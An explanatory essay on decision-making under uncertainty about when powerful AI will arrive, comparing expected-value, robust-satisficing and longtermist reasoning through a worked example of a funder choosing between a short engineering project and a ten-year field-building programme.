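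A long-range forecast can still look valuable on its own, because there is more uncertainty to remove and an early warning improves every decision until the event. With the same numbers, if the variance of the decision-maker's beliefs rises by about 5% for each period further ahead, a slight improvement in ten-period forecasts is worth 2.4 times as much as the same improvement in one-period forecasts.

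That comparison leaves out that later forecasts can replace earlier ones. A bad forecast for ten periods ahead does little harm if a good one for the same date arrives later. Millner and Heyen therefore gave a hypothetical decision-maker a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy to divide among horizons. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and hardly any went beyond ten, even when change was very expensive.

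### When the long-range forecast matters after all

This result depends on being able to change the plan repeatedly. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts such plans with a farmer's choice of crop. A farmer can't switch crops a couple of months after planting, so the forecast has to be good on planting day.

The model also assumes that a change takes effect at once. If it takes five years to train a researcher, a forecast that demand will jump next year comes four years too late. Decisions that cannot be undone are another exception. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't take them back after the next forecast.

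The squared loss also simplifies by treating errors in both directions as equally bad, as the costs in Simon's factory do. This should worry anyone planning for catastrophes, because being ready for powerful AI five years late could be far worse than being ready five years early.

Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker cannot influence the environment. They think this assumption fits a town adapting to climate change but not the world deciding how much carbon to emit. It also roughly fits a safety researcher, but not a government that could slow AI development.

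Slow or irreversible projects most need long-range forecasts, which have the weakest record. One way to reduce this problem is to choose slow projects that can easily change direction. In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended building up money, influence and supporters for a similar reason, since people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. A trained researcher can move to a new problem more easily than finished software can be adapted to one.

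### Two projects and three dates

The choice between slow and fast projects depends on the forecast. For example, a funder might choose between a two-year engineering project to make current AI systems safer and a ten-year programme to build a research field. The table gives invented figures for the benefit of each, in arbitrary units, for three possible arrival dates of powerful AI.

| Powerful AI arrives in | Probability | Engineering project | Field-building programme |
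|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 10 years | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| 25 years | 30% | 1 | 30 |
| Expected benefit | | 4.9 | 10.2 |

The engineering project loses value as the systems it was meant for go out of use. The field-building programme takes ten years, so it achieves nothing if AI arrives in three years, has only just finished if AI arrives in ten, and has had fifteen years to produce results if AI arrives in twenty-five.

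The median arrival date is ten years away. A funder who plans for that date alone will choose the engineering project, by 4 to 3, but one who uses the full spread of dates will choose field-building, by about two to one. Replacing the spread with its median makes the problem more tractable, since it takes one calculation instead of three, but in this case it reverses the decision.

Two forecasters can also have the same median but need different plans. If the probabilities were 45%, 40% and 15%, the median would still be ten years, but the engineering project would be the better choice, 6.25 to 5.7.

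Real forecasts are spread widely enough for this to matter. According to Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts in March 2026 implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the third and 24% after that. Putting the first two terms in the three-year row, the third in the ten-year row and the rest in the last row gives 7.1 for engineering and 7.6 for field-building. His median falls in the three-year row, where engineering scores 10 and field-building 0. The sorting is crude, and his median has since moved earlier, but a planner who used only the median would have missed how close the choice was.

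The field-building result depends heavily on the figure of 30 for the late case, since field-building comes out ahead only if that figure is above about 12. Cotton-Barratt's argument suggests that 30 may be too high, because by the time powerful AI arrives in 25 years the field may have grown large without the programme, and the extra people would then matter less.

A funder can also split the money. Suppose each project has diminishing returns, so its benefit rises with the square root of its share of the budget. Over the full spread, the best split is 19% for engineering and 81% for field-building, with an expected benefit of 11.3. A funder who planned only for the ten-year case would give engineering 64%. Over the full spread, that split is worth 10.0, slightly less than spending everything on field-building.

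### Choosing what is good enough in most futures

These calculations require probabilities, and many people who advise governments on long-term policy doubt that anyone has them. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts use a computer model to test candidate plans against a very large number of plausible futures. They then look for the conditions in which each plan fails, revise the plans and test them again. The revised plans often include warning signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that for problems such as climate change, seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

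*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The model simulated many different consumers and firms, whose choices affected the economy and later choices. There were too many combinations of parameter values to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them. The analysts then varied the five parameters that mattered most and measured each policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, in each future.

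The analysts mapped which policy was better at different probabilities, rather than producing a single forecast. The combined policy was better if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that markets would depart from standard assumptions, for example because technologies become cheaper as more people use them. As a last step, analysts search the full set of combinations for cases that contradict the recommendation.

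Part of this method can be done without a computer. If the chance of AI arriving in ten years is held at 40%, the field-building programme has the higher expected benefit whenever the chance of a 25-year wait is above 16%. A funder then only needs to judge whether that chance is above 16%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

The analysts often prefer a rule called "robust satisficing". Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the funder considers 3 units good enough. The engineering project reaches that level if AI arrives in 3 or 10 years, and field-building reaches it if AI arrives in 10 or 25 years. Giving engineering 64% of the money produces 8, 5 and 18.8 units on the three dates, all of which are good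 enough. The same split would be best if the funder planned only for the ten-year case. It has a lower expected benefit than the split that maximizes expected benefit, but its worst result is 5 units instead of 4.4.

### Is there a good reason to settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively defend robust satisficing by comparing it to an election. Each probability distribution that fits the evidence is a voter, and the policies are candidates. Under one rule, each voter backs the policy to which it assigns the highest expected value. Suppose 40% of voters prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a mix of tax and subsidy, so the mix wins. If someone then offers two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40% even though nobody has changed their mind about it. This is a serious fault in a method for choosing policies, because a planner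 can always divide one option into several slightly different ones.

Under approval voting, each voter can back every candidate that is good enough. Supporters of the mix can then approve both versions, so splitting the option does no harm. Robust satisficing works the same way.

The defence requires a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per person. Robalino and Lempert used regret, which changes when someone adds or removes an option. Mogensen and Thorstad also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be catastrophic.

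The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view and advises policymakers to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". A practical argument for this is that the result of counting futures depends on how the analyst divides them up. If the funder's table had rows for 2, 3, 4, 10 and 25 years, the engineering project would probably be good enough in four of the five and field-building in only two, even though nothing about AI would have changed. To prevent this, the analyst has to weight each future, and those weights look a lot like probabilities.

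Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this objection is hard to evade when the analyst counts futures. They think there may be an answer when the analyst counts probability distributions instead, because none of the distributions has to be the correct one. If the evidence is vague, a distribution's weight need not be the probability that it is true. They doubt this will convince everyone, and they note that another voting method might be better still.

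Robust satisficing also doesn't measure how far an outcome exceeds the funder's threshold. A plan that gives 3 units in every future passes, and so does one that gives 8, 5 and 18.8. If the funder raises the threshold from 3 to 5, the 64% split becomes the only one that passes on all three dates.

One badly estimated number can determine the result of an expected-value calculation. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these calculations work well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them, but are often the wrong tool for long-term planning. Mogensen and Thorstad note that there is hardly any evidence about which rule leads to better long-term decisions, because the tools for such planning are recent and the outcomes are decades away.

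### Benefits that last for centuries

Some people justify AI safety work by its effects on the very distant future. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines this argument. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. The challenge is that those effects may be so hard to predict that short-term benefits matter more.

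In Tarsney's models, an action may put the world into a better state, but each year an unrelated event may wipe out the difference. If the chance of such an event is r a year and the better state is worth one unit a year, the expected benefit is about 1/r units, or 100 units when r is 1%.

The result changes a lot if r is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. The expected benefit is then 90 + 10,000, or about 100 times the benefit at the most likely value of r. The case for acting on the far future is very strong when the calculation includes both possibilities, but it almost disappears if we use only a single best guess for r.

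However, the same calculation can give enormous weight to very unlikely possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance that r is one in a billion adds another 1,000 units, ten times the benefit from the most likely value. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we maximise expected value and accept decisions that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Otherwise, the case for longtermism may depend on plausible but uncertain claims about the world.

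AI safety depends less on this argument than some other long-term causes do. A planner who expects a substantial chance of catastrophe within 25 years can justify a great deal of work by its value to people alive today. That requires forecasting decades ahead, which is still difficult, but not a thousand years ahead.

### When nobody knows whether an action helps

Hilary Greaves raises a different problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost any action has unpredictable long-term effects. If you help someone cross the road, you slightly delay the traffic, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. Greaves argues that we can usually ignore such effects, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

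The harder cases are those with definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no clear way to weigh them against each other. Field-building in AI safety is plausibly one of these. New researchers may make AI systems safer, but they may also take jobs at AI companies and help powerful AI arrive sooner, or make a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities rather than a single best estimate. Suppose the programme's benefit in the 25-year case could be anything from −10 to 30. Its expected benefit is then between −1.8 and 10.2, while the engineering project's is 4.9. If the evidence doesn't favour any part of that range, the funder can't choose between the projects by comparing expected values.

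Shorter projects can have this problem too, since the engineering project could also make a dangerous system easier to sell. Modelling arrival dates in more detail would not solve it, because the uncertainty is about whether the programme helps. A funder could do more by finding out where people from earlier training programmes now work, which researchers can measure today.

### Planning for short or long timelines

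People who think powerful AI is close often advise others to work only on projects that will pay off within a year or two. They have some good reasons. Society would be least prepared if powerful AI arrived early, there is more concrete work to do on systems that already exist, and fewer people are working on the problem now than there will be later.

Ord accepts these reasons but objects to treating a short timeline as certain. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. On his forecast, there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Writing it is still the better choice for someone whose alternatives are worth half as much.

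If a project would be worthless if AI arrived before it paid off, and the chance of that is q, the project must otherwise be at least 1/(1 − q) times as good as a quick alternative to be worth doing. That is 1.25 times if q is 20%, and twice if q is 50%. In the interview with Wiblin, the losses for a five-year project fall in the same range, and are easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

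This calculation favors long projects more than Cotton-Barratt's argument does, because it includes the chance that a slow project will be too late but leaves out the extra value of work done while few people are doing it. Ord says that this second effect is sometimes larger. So the ratio for his book is at least 1.25 and could be much higher.

Long timelines also change which projects make sense. Nine years before Ord wrote the essay, there were no large language models. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, the balance of power between the United States and China may have shifted, and AI may have caused much higher unemployment. Ord therefore favours plans that do not rely on today's companies or politicians, and advises against compromising one's values to please them. He also warns that people who name a single year can lose credibility if their prediction does not come true.

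Ord thinks that governments give too little attention to early arrival, and that people who already work on AI safety may give too little to late arrival. If he is right, the two groups need different advice. He recommends that people specialise. Someone who can improve a current system this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. No one needs to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each plausible one.

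### Should planners wait until they know more?

Uncertainty about the date is a poor reason to do nothing. Ord compares it to the uncertainty facing a mayor whose town is next to a volcano that experts give a 20% chance of erupting next year. It would be irresponsible for the mayor to carry on as usual just because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord adds that some experts might expect an eruption within a year and others not for ten years or more. The town then needs an evacuation plan, which it can prepare quickly, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years.

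Waiting makes sense when useful information will arrive before the decision has to be made and delay does little harm. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is unlikely to clear up until events are already happening, and by then only crude responses will be available.

For example, suppose the funder keeps the money for three years to see whether powerful AI arrives early. If it does, it will be too late to start either project. If it doesn't, the funder knows that AI will arrive in year 10 or year 25, and can start the field-building programme. But the programme will now finish in year 13, which is too late for the ten-year case. Even if it loses none of its value in the 25-year case, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 30 = 9 units, compared with 10.2 from starting at once. Waiting therefore reduces the expected benefit by at least 1.2 units, despite what the funder learns about the arrival date.
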